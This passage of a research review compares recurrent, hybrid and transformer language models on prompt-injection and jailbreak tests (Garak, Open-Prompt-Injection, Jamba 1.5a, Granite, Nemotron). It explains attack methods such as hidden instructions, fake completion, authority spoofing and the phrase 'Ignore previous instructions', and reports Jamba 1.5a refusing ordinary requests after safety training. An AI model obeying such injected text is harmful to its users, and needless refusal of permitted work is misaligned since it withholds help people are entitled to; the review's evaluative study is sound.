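The Pile group is the best matched, since all five models were trained on 300 billion tokens and used the same tokenizer. The Falcon models are less alike than their shared data suggests. Falcon-Mamba had the best mathematics score of all nine models, so it may differ from Falcon-7B in training as well as architecture.

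### Four tests from the Garak scanner

The prompts come from Garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for known vulnerabilities. Llewellyn and colleagues picked four of its tests, all of which a program can score.

**Terminal escape codes.** The attacker tries to get the model to output ANSI codes, which make a text terminal change colour, ring its bell or display a link. These codes can disrupt an application that passes the model's output straight to a terminal. Some prompts ask for a code, and others ask the model to repeat or decode one. The attack succeeds if the raw code appears in the output.

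The endless repetition prompt asks the model to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. Models sometimes stop repeating the word and start reproducing training data. Garak counts any text other than the repeated word or a refusal as a success, so a high score doesn't prove that the model leaked training data.

**Hidden instructions.** The model has to translate a text from English to French, but the text contains an instruction to print a particular phrase instead. Some prompts are written as if the translation were finished and the user had moved on to another request. The attack succeeds if the phrase appears in the output.

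**Invented packages.** The prompt asks for JavaScript code to do a task such as connecting to a database. An attempt counts as a success if the code uses a package that doesn't exist in npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. An attacker could register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

Llewellyn and colleagues call all four tests prompt injection, but only the hidden-instructions test fits the usual meaning. In the other three, the request comes openly from the user, and the package prompts contain nothing hostile. The tests also score failures to follow instructions inconsistently. A base model counts as robust if it can't follow an instruction to decode an escape code, but as vulnerable if it can't follow one to repeat a word.

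### Why near-duplicate prompts overstate certainty

The researchers ran every prompt 25 times on each model. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.75. Repetition shows how consistently a model fails on a given prompt, but it doesn't make the prompts more varied, and Garak's sets contain many near-copies. For instance, the request to connect to the ArangoDB database appears in four wordings.

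Suppose a test has ten prompts, of which eight are rewordings of one request and the other two are unrelated. If the attack always succeeds with the repeated request and always fails with the other two, the raw attack success rate is 200 out of 250 trials, or 80%, with a standard error of only 2.5 points. But the test covers three topics and the attack succeeds on one of them, so weighting topics equally gives a rate of 33%.

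To correct for this, Llewellyn and colleagues group the prompts by meaning. A small language model turns each prompt into a vector, and a clustering procedure merges the prompts with the most similar vectors. Prompt i, in group k, then has x_i successes out of m_i tries:

x_i ~ Binomial(m_i, p_k), with p_a = (p_1 + … + p_S) / S.

Here p_k is the success rate for group k, S is the number of groups and p_a is the overall success rate. Before seeing any results, the researchers assume that every value of p_k between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They also treat S as unknown, and initially expect about half as many groups as prompts. They then draw 10,000 values of S and weight each by how well the resulting grouping explains the observed successes, which gives a range of plausible overall rates. If the assumptions hold, the 90% credible interval contains the true rate with 90% probability.

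In the ten-prompt example, with the three groups fixed, the estimate would be 36%. This is slightly above 33% because the analysis doesn't assume that zero in 25 tries means a true rate of zero.

Grouping clearly improved predictions for held-out prompts. On escape codes, the prediction score for Mamba-2.8b (higher is better) rose from −567.3 without groups to −96.8 with them. On hidden instructions, it rose only from −247.6 to −220.0. However, the version without groups is easy to beat because it assumes that every prompt has the same success rate. A version with a separate rate for each prompt would have been harder to beat.

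The intervals are probably still too narrow to support claims about attacks in general, because the formula averages over the topics in the test and ignores the uncertainty from the choice of topics. In the ten-prompt example, the 90% interval runs from about 34% to 39%, although results on three topics are very weak evidence of how the model would handle a fourth.

The hidden-instructions test combines three target phrases with three ways of introducing them, but the analysis splits the prompts into 39 groups, many of which seem to differ only in punctuation or layout. This may be because layout affects the success rate, which would lead the analysis to favour groupings that keep such prompts apart. Whatever the reason, the analysis counts close copies as separate topics, which it was meant to avoid.

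### Results for models with the same training data

Llewellyn and colleagues plot the success rates with their credible intervals and describe the differences in words, but they do not tabulate the numbers. The paper therefore shows which model did worse more clearly than how much worse it did.

Mamba models tended to be weaker on terminal escape codes. In the Pile group, Mamba and Mamba-2 were slightly more vulnerable than the other models, though Mamba-2's interval overlapped too much with the others' to support a firm conclusion. Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon-7B, even after accounting for uncertainty.

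This weakness may partly reflect skill, because a model can fail the test only if it knows a code or copies it correctly. Falcon-Mamba was the best of the nine models at mathematics and the least robust on escape codes. Mamba-2.8b also answered more questions correctly than Pythia-2.8b on the clean prompts of RoBench-25.

The transformers did worse on endless repetition, except for Transformer++, which was relatively robust. Pythia was marginally more vulnerable than the Mamba models in its group, and the transformers in the other two groups showed the same weakness.

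Transformers were generally more robust on hidden instructions and invented packages. Transformer++ was again an exception, this time because it was more vulnerable. The researchers found no other consistent differences among the Mamba variants, and the hybrid in the Pile group was not noticeably safer than the pure recurrent models.

Some of these differences could be chance. Nine models and four tests give 36 intervals, and three or four should miss the true rate even if the statistical assumptions are correct.

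### Two transformers trained on the Pile

Transformer++ and Pythia have the same number of layers, tokenizer and training text, and nearly the same number of parameters, but their results differ on three of the four tests. Pythia was weaker on repetition, and Transformer++ was weaker on hidden instructions and packages. So two transformers can differ as much as a transformer and a Mamba model.

Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that the explanation may lie in Transformer++'s training recipe and specifications, which are closest to those of Llama-3.2-3B. They leave the matter to future work. But Llama-3.2-3B was vulnerable to repetition and Transformer++ wasn't, so that similarity doesn't explain everything.

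Transformer++, Mamba, Mamba-2 and the Pile hybrid all come from the Hugging Face account of Mamba's developers, while the research group EleutherAI released Pythia. Models from one developer probably share more of their training setup, which makes Transformer++ a better comparison for Mamba than Pythia is. The transformer's advantage on hidden instructions and invented packages disappears when Transformer++ is the baseline. The general finding that transformers resist these two attacks better therefore depends on Pythia, Falcon-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, none of which comes from Mamba-2.8b's developers.

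### Llamba and its teachers

Llamba-3B and Llama-3.2-3B look like the closest pair in the study. Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llamba*, describe how they built the recurrent model from a Llama transformer by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They replaced each attention layer with a Mamba-2 layer and then proceeded in three steps:

1. Train each Mamba-2 layer so that the weights it gives to earlier tokens resemble the teacher's attention weights.
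2. Train each block separately to reproduce the output of the teacher's corresponding block.
3. Copy the teacher's remaining weights, including its feed-forward layers, and train the whole student to match the teacher's predictions.

Distilling Llamba took 10 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 9 trillion used to train Llama-3.2-3B. Llamba scored slightly higher than its teacher on average over eight benchmarks, but lower on the MMLU exam (52.7% against 60.4%).

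Llewellyn and colleagues found Llamba more robust than Llama-3.2-3B on endless repetition. They conclude that distillation into Mamba-2 changes how a model responds to attack. That may well be true, but the comparison can't show that the recurrent layers are responsible, because the study tested the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, while Llamba was distilled from the Instruct version. The last part of Llamba's training also used a much larger teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and OpenHermes-2.5, a dataset of instructions and answers.

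An instruction-tuned teacher could easily pass on better behaviour in this test. A model that has learned to follow instructions will keep repeating the word, and one that has learned to decline pointless requests will refuse. Garak counts both as resistance. Running the same prompts on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would show how much of Llamba's advantage its teacher already had.

### Models with similar mathematics scores

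People who deploy an existing model often care more about how well it does the job than about its training data. Llewellyn and colleagues therefore also compared models of similar ability, using mathematics as an example. They combined MathQA, the GSM8K word problems and three MMLU mathematics exams, from elementary to college level. They ran each question 25 times at the temperature where the model was most accurate, and grouped similar questions the same way they had grouped similar attacks.

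Mathematical ability correlated only weakly with robustness on all four tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result in a much larger test of AI agents. Across 19 models, the correlation between injection success and scores on the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro was −0.28.

The clearest architectural differences appeared among models with mid-range mathematics scores. Llamba was substantially more robust than the comparable models on escape codes and repetition, but less robust on invented packages. Models with any Mamba-2 layers, including the Pile hybrid and Llamba, were the most vulnerable to hidden instructions. Falcon-Mamba had the highest mathematics score and average robustness on everything except escape codes.

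The result on hidden instructions is the most relevant to prompt injection. It is weak evidence against the idea that a few attention layers are enough to protect a hybrid, because Llamba's instruction-tuned teachers may have made it better at following instructions, and so more likely to follow injected ones.

Mathematics scores are also a doubtful way to match small base models for capability. Bick and colleagues report that a Mamba-2 model of about this size scored 25.7% on the full MMLU exam, where random guessing gives 25%. If two models are guessing, equal scores don't show that they are equally capable. A test of whether each model can follow an ordinary instruction in the middle of a text would be more relevant to this attack.

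### Jamba against two Llama models

Le Mercier and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which can follow an injected command more reliably. Their benchmark was Open-Prompt-Injection, from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which gives the model one task and hides another in the text it is given. To save computation, they kept three of the benchmark's seven tasks: judging sentiment, detecting spam and spotting duplicate sentences.

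The benchmark includes five attacks. The naive attack adds only the injected instruction. The escape attack puts special characters, such as line breaks, before the instruction to separate it from the surrounding text. The "ignore" attack adds a command to disregard earlier instructions, and the fake completion attack adds text implying that the model has already finished the user's task. The combined attack uses all of these techniques.

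The table shows the attack success value, which measures how well the model performs the injected task. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is safer.

| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Ignore | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

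The combined attack's score was 1.52 times the naive attack's on Jamba, 1.27 times on the smaller Llama and 0.61 times on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues interpret the text that the combined attack adds before the injected instruction as a HiSPA-like trigger. They suggest that this trigger damages the hidden state in Jamba's Mamba layers, so the model retains less of the user's task. They describe the result as clean evidence of a weakness specific to SSMs and compare it to RoBench-25, where similar triggers lowered Mamba's score but not Pythia's.

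### Whether the effect is specific to SSMs

The separate attacks don't support that reading very well. Fake completion alone multiplied the score by 1.46 on both Jamba and the 70B Llama, which has no recurrent state to damage. The absolute rise was larger on Jamba, at 0.223 against 0.126, so there may be some difference left to explain. But the same kind of text also did most of the harm to Mamba on RoBench-25, and if it works by overwriting a recurrent state, it shouldn't help an attacker against a large transformer.

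The fall on the 70B model has a different cause. Telling it to ignore earlier instructions reduced the score from 0.272 to 0.142, and the combined attack contains the same instruction. In a footnote, Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the reversal to this "ignore" component rather than to the HiSPA-like prefix, but elsewhere they list "ignore" among the strategies from which they build their triggers. If it belongs to the trigger, the 70B model resists part of the trigger. Otherwise, the combined attack is a poor measure of the trigger's effect, and fake completion alone would be a better one.

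A plausible explanation is that the 70B model has learned to recognise "Ignore previous instructions" as a sign of an attack. It is the best-known injection, and developers have had good reason to train against it. This would be an effect of post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining. The three models had different post-training. AI21 Labs tuned Jamba, and Meta tuned the two Llamas, which also behaved quite differently from each other.

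Jamba had the highest score even with the naive attack, which contains no trigger. The gap between the two Llamas (0.131) was larger than the gap between Jamba and the smaller Llama (0.087).

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The published standard deviations run from 0.06 to 0.18. If they describe the spread over nine pairings of user task and injected task, and the scores are independent, Jamba's rise from the naive to the combined attack is almost four standard errors, so it is probably real. But the claim about architecture depends on Jamba's score rising more than a transformer's. Its rise exceeds the 8B Llama's by 0.146, or about 1.8 standard errors.

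Results from other transformers are even harder to reconcile with an SSM-specific weakness. In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024), the success rate on an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 10.6% with a naive attack to 75.3% with fake completion and 86.0% with a combined attack. The combined attack thus raised the rate about eightfold on a pure transformer, compared with about 1.5-fold on Jamba. In the same experiment, fake completion raised the rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.9% to 95.3%, whereas Le Mercier and colleagues saw a slight fall on that model. The effect of a trigger evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

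In the original tests of the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, on models that included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the combined attack was the strongest overall and fake completion the second strongest. Jamba therefore follows the usual pattern. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to the combined attack, and the benchmark's developers suspected that this was because they follow instructions better. The 70B Llama doesn't fit that trend.

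The hand-written triggers barely affected Jamba's recall on RoBench-25, so it would be odd if similar text made it forget the user's task. An instruction at the start of a prompt might be easier to lose than a fact, but Le Mercier and colleagues didn't test this. They could ask Jamba after the trigger what the user had asked for. If it answers correctly and still carries out the injected task, it has not forgotten the user's task.

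A damaged recurrent state could still matter in a hybrid if it corrupts the queries that attention uses to look up earlier text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) gives this idea some support by finding that the linear-attention layers in hybrids help to build those queries. However, its experiments tested normal retrieval rather than attacks, and they covered Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a related design, whereas Jamba uses the original Mamba.

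### How much released transformers differ

The gaps between Jamba and the Llamas are small compared with those among models that Le Mercier and colleagues didn't test. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports average injection success between 83.8% and 89.7% on three open-weight transformers, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B followed 47.0% of injections and Llama-3.1-8B followed 27.1%, although the two did about equally well on the user's task without an attack. The study gives training recipe and chat format as plausible reasons for the difference.

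*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on model family and training method than on general capability. Nguyen and colleagues reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable cases just by adding defensive instructions to the prompt. This 44-point drop is larger than any difference between Jamba and a Llama under the same attack, except those between Jamba and the 70B model under the "ignore" and combined attacks.

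### Newer tests and longer documents

Hybrids are still largely missing from newer injection benchmarks. The 19 models in *INFUSE* include no Mamba, RWKV or Jamba model.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) may include one hybrid of a different kind. It tests injections in papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads, with documents of up to tens of thousands of tokens. The most effective hand-written attack was authority spoofing, in which the injected text appears to come from someone the model should trust, such as a conference committee that wants a paper accepted. Its success rate averaged 98% over the four tasks on both Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen3-8B, a transformer. The paper doesn't state Qwen3.5-9B's architecture, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models appear to combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. Both rates are so close to 100% that an architectural difference would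 hardly show, and the two models also differ in training.

A recurrent state gradually loses old material, so an instruction near the end of a long document might influence a recurrent model more than the user's request at the beginning. Liu and colleagues found that injections in the middle or at the end worked better than those at the front, especially in emails and code reviews. But their default model for these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a transformer, so the advantage of late injections isn't unique to recurrent models. To find out whether recurrence increases this advantage, researchers would have to test the same injection at different positions in the same documents on a hybrid and a comparable transformer.

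## Refusal and jailbreak tests of released models

AI21 and IBM have published safety scores in which their instruction-tuned hybrids, Jamba and Granite 4.0, did about as well as comparable transformers. These scores are weak evidence about jailbreak robustness, because they come from the developers or from a company AI21 paid, and none of these companies says how many of the test prompts were jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests.

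### Jamba 1.5 Mini before and after safety training

The most informative result comes from testing one hybrid twice. In April 2025, AI21 presented Jamba 1.5a, a version of Jamba 1.5 Mini with extra safety training from Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing and training. In *Jamba 1.5a*, Boettcher (2025) calls the original the "base model", but AI21 had already trained it to follow instructions and respect a code of conduct.

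Enkrypt used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard method minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a positive constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula uses only the probabilities of whole answers, so developers can apply it to hybrids in the same way as to transformers.

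Enkrypt attacked Jamba 1.5 Mini to find its weaknesses, then built 690 training prompts around them. It combined these with a general set of over 50,000 prompts and trained the model in rounds, attacking it between rounds to find new material. According to AI21's announcement of *Jamba 1.5a*, the companies also used rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the good ones.

At least some of the 690 prompts are jailbreaks. One of the two prompts that Boettcher prints is a question about how a group would spread divisive propaganda, framed as part of a study, with an instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here is". The preferred answer to both printed prompts is a stock refusal that names the category of the request.

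Enkrypt AI then tested the two Jamba models and four others in five categories, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) subjects. Lower scores indicate safer models. Enkrypt AI's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025) gives the "harmful tests" scores as percentages of harmful outputs.

| Model | Harmful tests | Bias | CBRN | Toxicity | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.67 | 87.86 | 14.00 | 13.64 | 78.67 |
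| Jamba 1.5a | 14.44 | 81.65 | 10.33 | 2.73 | 49.78 |
| Mistral Small | 60.56 | 85.79 | 11.83 | 5.45 | 79.11 |
| Aya-23-8B | 58.89 | 90.44 | 9.17 | 13.36 | 80.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.44 | 86.30 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 24.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.78 | 87.08 | 7.33 | 0.55 | 46.67 |

Before the extra training, Jamba scored about the same as two transformers, Mistral Small and Aya-23-8B, on the harmful tests. All six scores in that column are whole multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the test had 180 prompts. Jamba would then have produced harmful output on 111 of them, Mistral Small on 109 and Aya on 106. The sampling error on the difference between two such scores would be about five percentage points, so these gaps could easily be chance.

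The extra training reduced Jamba's failures from 111 to 26, a drop far too large to be chance. The improvement on CBRN subjects is less certain. Those scores are consistent with a set of 600 prompts, in which case failures would have fallen from 84 to 62, just under two standard errors. Aya had a lower CBRN score than Jamba 1.5a without help from Enkrypt.

Jamba's architecture and pretraining stayed the same, so the 47-point fall on the harmful tests comes from post-training alone. This fall is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models. A hybrid and a transformer with different safety training could therefore differ by tens of points for reasons unrelated to recurrence. The result also shows that a model made mostly of Mamba layers can learn to refuse through a standard training method.

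Enkrypt both trained Jamba 1.5a and graded how much safer it had become. Boettcher doesn't state whether Enkrypt kept the test prompts out of the training data. Even if it did, a model trained on one company's idea of a harmful request will probably do better on that company's tests than on someone else's. The published scores also don't measure how well Jamba 1.5a resists an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

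Boettcher also writes that Jamba 1.5a beats GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use. It ranks above both on Enkrypt's leaderboard, where it rose from 80th to 11th of more than 125 models. But Claude 3 Haiku scored better than Jamba 1.5a in four of the five categories, and GPT-4o mini did in three. Claude 3 Haiku also has a better unweighted average across the five categories (30.9 versus 31.8, where lower is better), so the overall ranking must weight the categories unequally or include other tests.

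### More refusals on ordinary requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful tests, so a safety result also needs a measure of lost usefulness. Boettcher reports refusal rates on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests based on what real users asked chatbots. The overall refusal rate rose from 3% to 10.2%, and complete refusals rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. The rest were partial refusals, in which the model adds a disclaimer and gives a general answer.

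Some of the new refusals are hard to defend. Jamba 1.5a declined to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical. It also declined to explain how one user of a Linux server could steal another's password through command-line parameters, which system administrators need to know to prevent it. And it refused to write a persuasive essay criticising the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare. Boettcher presents these refusals as examples of the safeguards working.

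The benchmark scores barely changed. Arena Hard fell from 43.4 to 42.9, and MMLU-Pro rose from 44.67 to 44.86. Boettcher attributes the drop on Arena Hard to the refusals. Most of the seven extra refusals per hundred requests were partial, and a partial answer can still earn credit, which may explain why the score fell by only half a point.

Part of the drop on Enkrypt's harmful tests may likewise come from a general reluctance to answer rather than a better ability to recognise harmful requests. A tester could separate the two by pairing each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one and comparing the refusal rates.

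### AI21's own attack prompts

AI21 had already tested the original Jamba 1.5 models on a much larger set of prompts. *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI* describes 60 rules for what the model should refuse to do, with 1,000 attack prompts per rule. The printed examples use familiar jailbreak tricks, such as stray symbols, mock-archaic English and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with numbers. A judge model rated how badly each answer broke the rule, from 1 for no violation to 10 for an extreme one.

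Jamba 1.5 Mini averaged 5.449 and Jamba 1.5 Large averaged 5.906. AI21 then began every prompt with a system message that set out the rules and told the model to warn the user and ask for clarification before refusing. This lowered Mini's average to 5.070 and Large's to 5.062. AI21's targets were 6 without the message and 5 with it, so both models met the first target and narrowly missed the second.

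These averages can't be converted into attack success rates. A mean of 5 could come from mild violations throughout, or from perfect refusals on half the prompts and almost complete compliance on the rest. The rules also cover much more than most jailbreak tests do. They prohibit supporting violence, but also implying that the model has a body and showing a bias toward Western culture. The judge's instructions, as published by AI21, contain the answer and the rule but not the user's request, which can make it harder to tell whether an answer gave the user what they wanted.

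AI21 tested no other company's models on these prompts, so the results don't allow a comparison with transformers. The system message helped the larger model more, lowering its average by 0.84, compared with 0.38 for the smaller model, and the two ended up almost equal.

A system message is also the kind of early instruction that a hidden state poisoning attack is meant to make a model forget. AI21 gives no scores for long prompts, where the message would be far back in the text. The later Jamba-1.7-Mini resisted the hand-written triggers of Le Mercier and colleagues, which gives some reason to expect that it would remember a system message, though it might still not follow it.

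AI21's *Jamba-1.5 models* page lists the safety benchmarks RealToxicity, which measures how often a model produces toxic text, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Neither tests resistance to jailbreaks. The larger model did better on RealToxicity (6.7 against 8.1, where lower is better) but broke the code of conduct more seriously when attacked, so a toxicity score is a poor substitute for a jailbreak test.

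### What outsiders can check

Two outside companies tested Jamba for AI21. Haize Labs announced in December 2024 that it had attacked the model with its automated testing platform, and Enkrypt's work followed in 2025. AI21 told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, that it had paid both companies.

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* credits AI21 for naming the risks it tests for, the companies it hired and the training methods it uses to reduce those risks. It gives no credit for reproducibility because neither AI21 nor its contractors released the prompts and code needed to repeat the risk tests. Enkrypt did publish the prompts it built for Jamba's training, so other researchers can study those, but they can't rerun the test that produced the fall from 61.67 to 14.44.

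The results are also for an old model. When CRFM asked for safety scores before and after training for Jamba 1.6, AI21 replied that it had used the same process and pointed to the Jamba 1.5a results. CRFM gave no credit because the figures came from a different model. AI21 has since released Jamba 1.7 and a new family, Jamba2. The two versions of Jamba 1.5 Mini show that a change in post-training alone can make old safety scores useless.

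### IBM's scores for Granite 4.0

Granite 4.0 offers a closer comparison because IBM developed both its transformer and its hybrids. IBM reports scores on two safety benchmarks for all four instruction-tuned models, with higher scores being safer. SALAD-Bench is a public set of about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories, with extra subsets that include some of the questions combined with known jailbreaks. AttaQ, which IBM researchers created, has about 1,400 questions designed to provoke harmful answers on subjects such as violence, deception and drug abuse.

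| Model | Parameters | Attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-Micro | 3 billion | 40 | 0 | 97.06 | 86.05 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 3 billion | 4 | 36 | 96.28 | 84.44 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | 7 billion | 4 | 36 | 97.77 | 86.61 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 32 billion | 4 | 36 | 97.30 | 86.64 |

The two 3-billion-parameter models are the closest match, and the transformer did slightly better on both benchmarks. If the scores are percentages of safe answers, the hybrid gave unsafe answers to 3.72% of the SALAD-Bench questions and the transformer to 2.94%. On AttaQ, the difference of 1.61 points would be about 23 questions, which could be chance because the sampling error on that difference is about 1.3 points. The SALAD-Bench difference is less likely to be chance if IBM used the whole set.

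The two larger hybrids scored higher than the transformer on both benchmarks, though they also have more parameters. H-Tiny has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, fewer than the transformer's 3 billion. H-Tiny also scored highest on SALAD-Bench, which would be unlikely if Mamba-2 layers made refusals much less reliable.

IBM doesn't say whether its 3-billion-parameter hybrid and transformer models had the same training. It describes the fine-tuning data only for the whole family, as a mix of public datasets, its own synthetic data and a smaller human-curated set. The two models also differ in width and in how they represent word order. The hybrid scored 36.15 on Arena Hard and the transformer 25.84, so they answer ordinary requests quite differently, whatever the cause. Even so, few released models offer a better starting point for a controlled jailbreak experiment.

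IBM doesn't name any jailbreak attack in its results or specify which parts of SALAD-Bench it used, so the scores may cover only plain harmful questions. Scores near 97 on such questions leave little room to distinguish between models, and two models that refuse almost every direct request could still respond very differently to role play or an optimised suffix.

On 7 October 2025, IBM added a default system prompt with an instruction to give "professional, accurate, and safe" responses. IBM doesn't state whether the safety scores date from before or after this change, which adds further uncertainty. Researchers should report jailbreak results with and without the default prompt, since anyone who runs the weights can remove it.

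### How Nvidia trains Nemotron 3 to refuse

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 hybrids are newer than Granite 4.0, and their technical reports describe the safety training in some detail. For the smallest model, Nvidia used pairs of good and bad answers to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). For harmful prompts, the good answer is safe and the bad one is a harmful answer that Nvidia obtained by using jailbreak templates or asking directly. For safe prompts, the good answer is helpful and the bad one is an unnecessary refusal.

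From those unnecessary refusals, the reward model learns to give lower scores to refusals of harmless requests, which addresses the problem that appeared in Jamba 1.5a. If an outside researcher tests Nemotron with jailbreak templates like those Nvidia used, a good result may show only that the model has learned to resist those templates. The researcher would also need attacks that Nvidia didn't use.

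In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia replaces the choice between answering and refusing with several kinds of response. The model may offer supportive resources such as a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest. Many jailbreak tests check for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as compliance, so they would wrongly count a safe partial answer as a successful attack.

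*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds training against prompt injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools. One hybrid, Nemotron 3 Super, writes the attacks, and another, Nemotron 3 Nano, tries to resist them. A program checks whether the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with the arguments the attacker wanted. The check is clear and repeatable, but an agent that called the tool with slightly different arguments might still pass. The method is a form of adversarial training, although the attacks are ordinary text rather than the optimised changes used on image classifiers.

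These methods don't depend on the recurrent layers, and Nvidia could train a transformer in the same way. A Nemotron model's safety score, good or poor, would therefore not by itself show whether hybrids are naturally resistant or weak. Le Mercier and colleagues independently tested Nemotron-3-Nano too, but they measured lost context, not refusal.

### Models without a published jailbreak test

No jailbreak study of RWKV appears to have been published. The RWKV-7 models that Peng and colleagues released are base models, so a tester would first have to train one to refuse. There also seems to be no published jailbreak test of the instruction-tuned Falcon-Mamba or of Falcon-H1, a hybrid family from the same developer, the Technology Innovation Institute.

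The most important missing test is of Falcon-Mamba, a purely recurrent model with instruction tuning. It would show whether reliable refusal requires attention layers, which tests of Jamba and Granite cannot show because both models have them.

Other instruction-tuned models that combine attention with linear attention or another recurrent layer include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Google's RecurrentGemma. RecurrentGemma would be particularly useful to test because Google also released Gemma, a transformer family with similar training. A jailbreak score for any of these hybrids alone would be weak evidence of how recurrence affects robustness, for the same reason that Jamba's scores are.

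### Judging a model that never refuses

Because so few recurrent models have safety training, some researchers have studied jailbreak prompts on base models instead, where the usual scoring methods fail. Thapliyal, whose certified jailbreak detector uses an S4 layer, ran two standard judges on the output of Mamba-130M, a small base model. Neither the judge that looks for refusal phrases nor the one that looks for compliance phrases detected any of the jailbreaks.

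Thapliyal attributes this to a mismatch between the method and the model. Mamba-130M has no safety training and doesn't produce the standard refusals that such judges rely on. A base model's continuation can be useless to an attacker without being a refusal, so the missing refusals don't mean that every attack succeeded.

A detector that uses only the prompt avoids this problem. The logistic regression that outperformed Thapliyal's certified detector uses only the average of a prompt's token embeddings, the vectors Mamba looks up for each token before its layers run. It flagged all 520 harmful requests in the public benchmark AdvBench and 398 of 400 in another, HarmBench. On both, it almost always scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones.

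Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so the detector had little information beyond each prompt's vocabulary. AdvBench requests tend to contain direct verbs such as "make" and "create" followed by something dangerous. Of Thapliyal's 80 harmless prompts, 50 were questions on sensitive subjects such as security and chemistry, which makes the task harder, but 80 is a small sample. The result is an important baseline for studies of Mamba's internal layers, because a signal present before the first layer isn't evidence of what the layers do.

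### Probing the layers of Mamba and GPT-J

In the workshop paper *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) studied whether a model's internal activity differs between jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones. They compared GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, with a Mamba model that they call Mamba-2. Both are base models.

They took prompts from a public dataset that labels each one as a jailbreak or benign, and used 240 for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba. For each model they then followed the same steps:

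1. Feed in a prompt and record the vector that a chosen layer produces at every token.
2. Stack the results for all prompts into a three-dimensional array of tokens, vector coordinates and prompts.
3. Compress the array so that a few numbers describe each prompt.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts using those numbers, and test it on prompts left out of its training.

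The compression is called a CP decomposition. It approximates each entry of the array as a sum of R products,

X_ijk ≈ Σ_r a_r(i) b_r(j) c_r(k),

where i is the token position, j the coordinate and k the prompt. The values c_1(k) to c_R(k) are the description of prompt k. If jailbreaks share a pattern across positions and coordinates, one of the R terms can capture it, and its value will be large for jailbreaks and small for other prompts.

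The table gives the range of scores, in per cent, over two layers at each depth and four types of classifier. The mixer is the part of a Mamba layer that contains the recurrence.

| Part of the model | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention | 76.6–84.5 | 77.1–92.5 | 76.2–94.5 |
| GPT-J, layer output | 52.9–70.1 | 69.6–76.2 | 71.2–93.3 |
| Mamba, mixer | 76.0–79.0 | 90.5–94.2 | 77.5–81.5 |
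| Mamba, block output | 75.5–77.2 | 76.7–86.0 | 79.2–89.0 |

The best detection scores are almost identical, at 94.5% for GPT-J and 94.2% for Mamba, so the study gives no reason to think jailbreaks are easier to detect in one architecture than the other. The signal in Mamba's mixers was strongest in the middle of the network. Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that attention and the mixer carry more information than whole-layer outputs. This is true in the middle layers, but near the end of both networks the best layer output was about as good or better.

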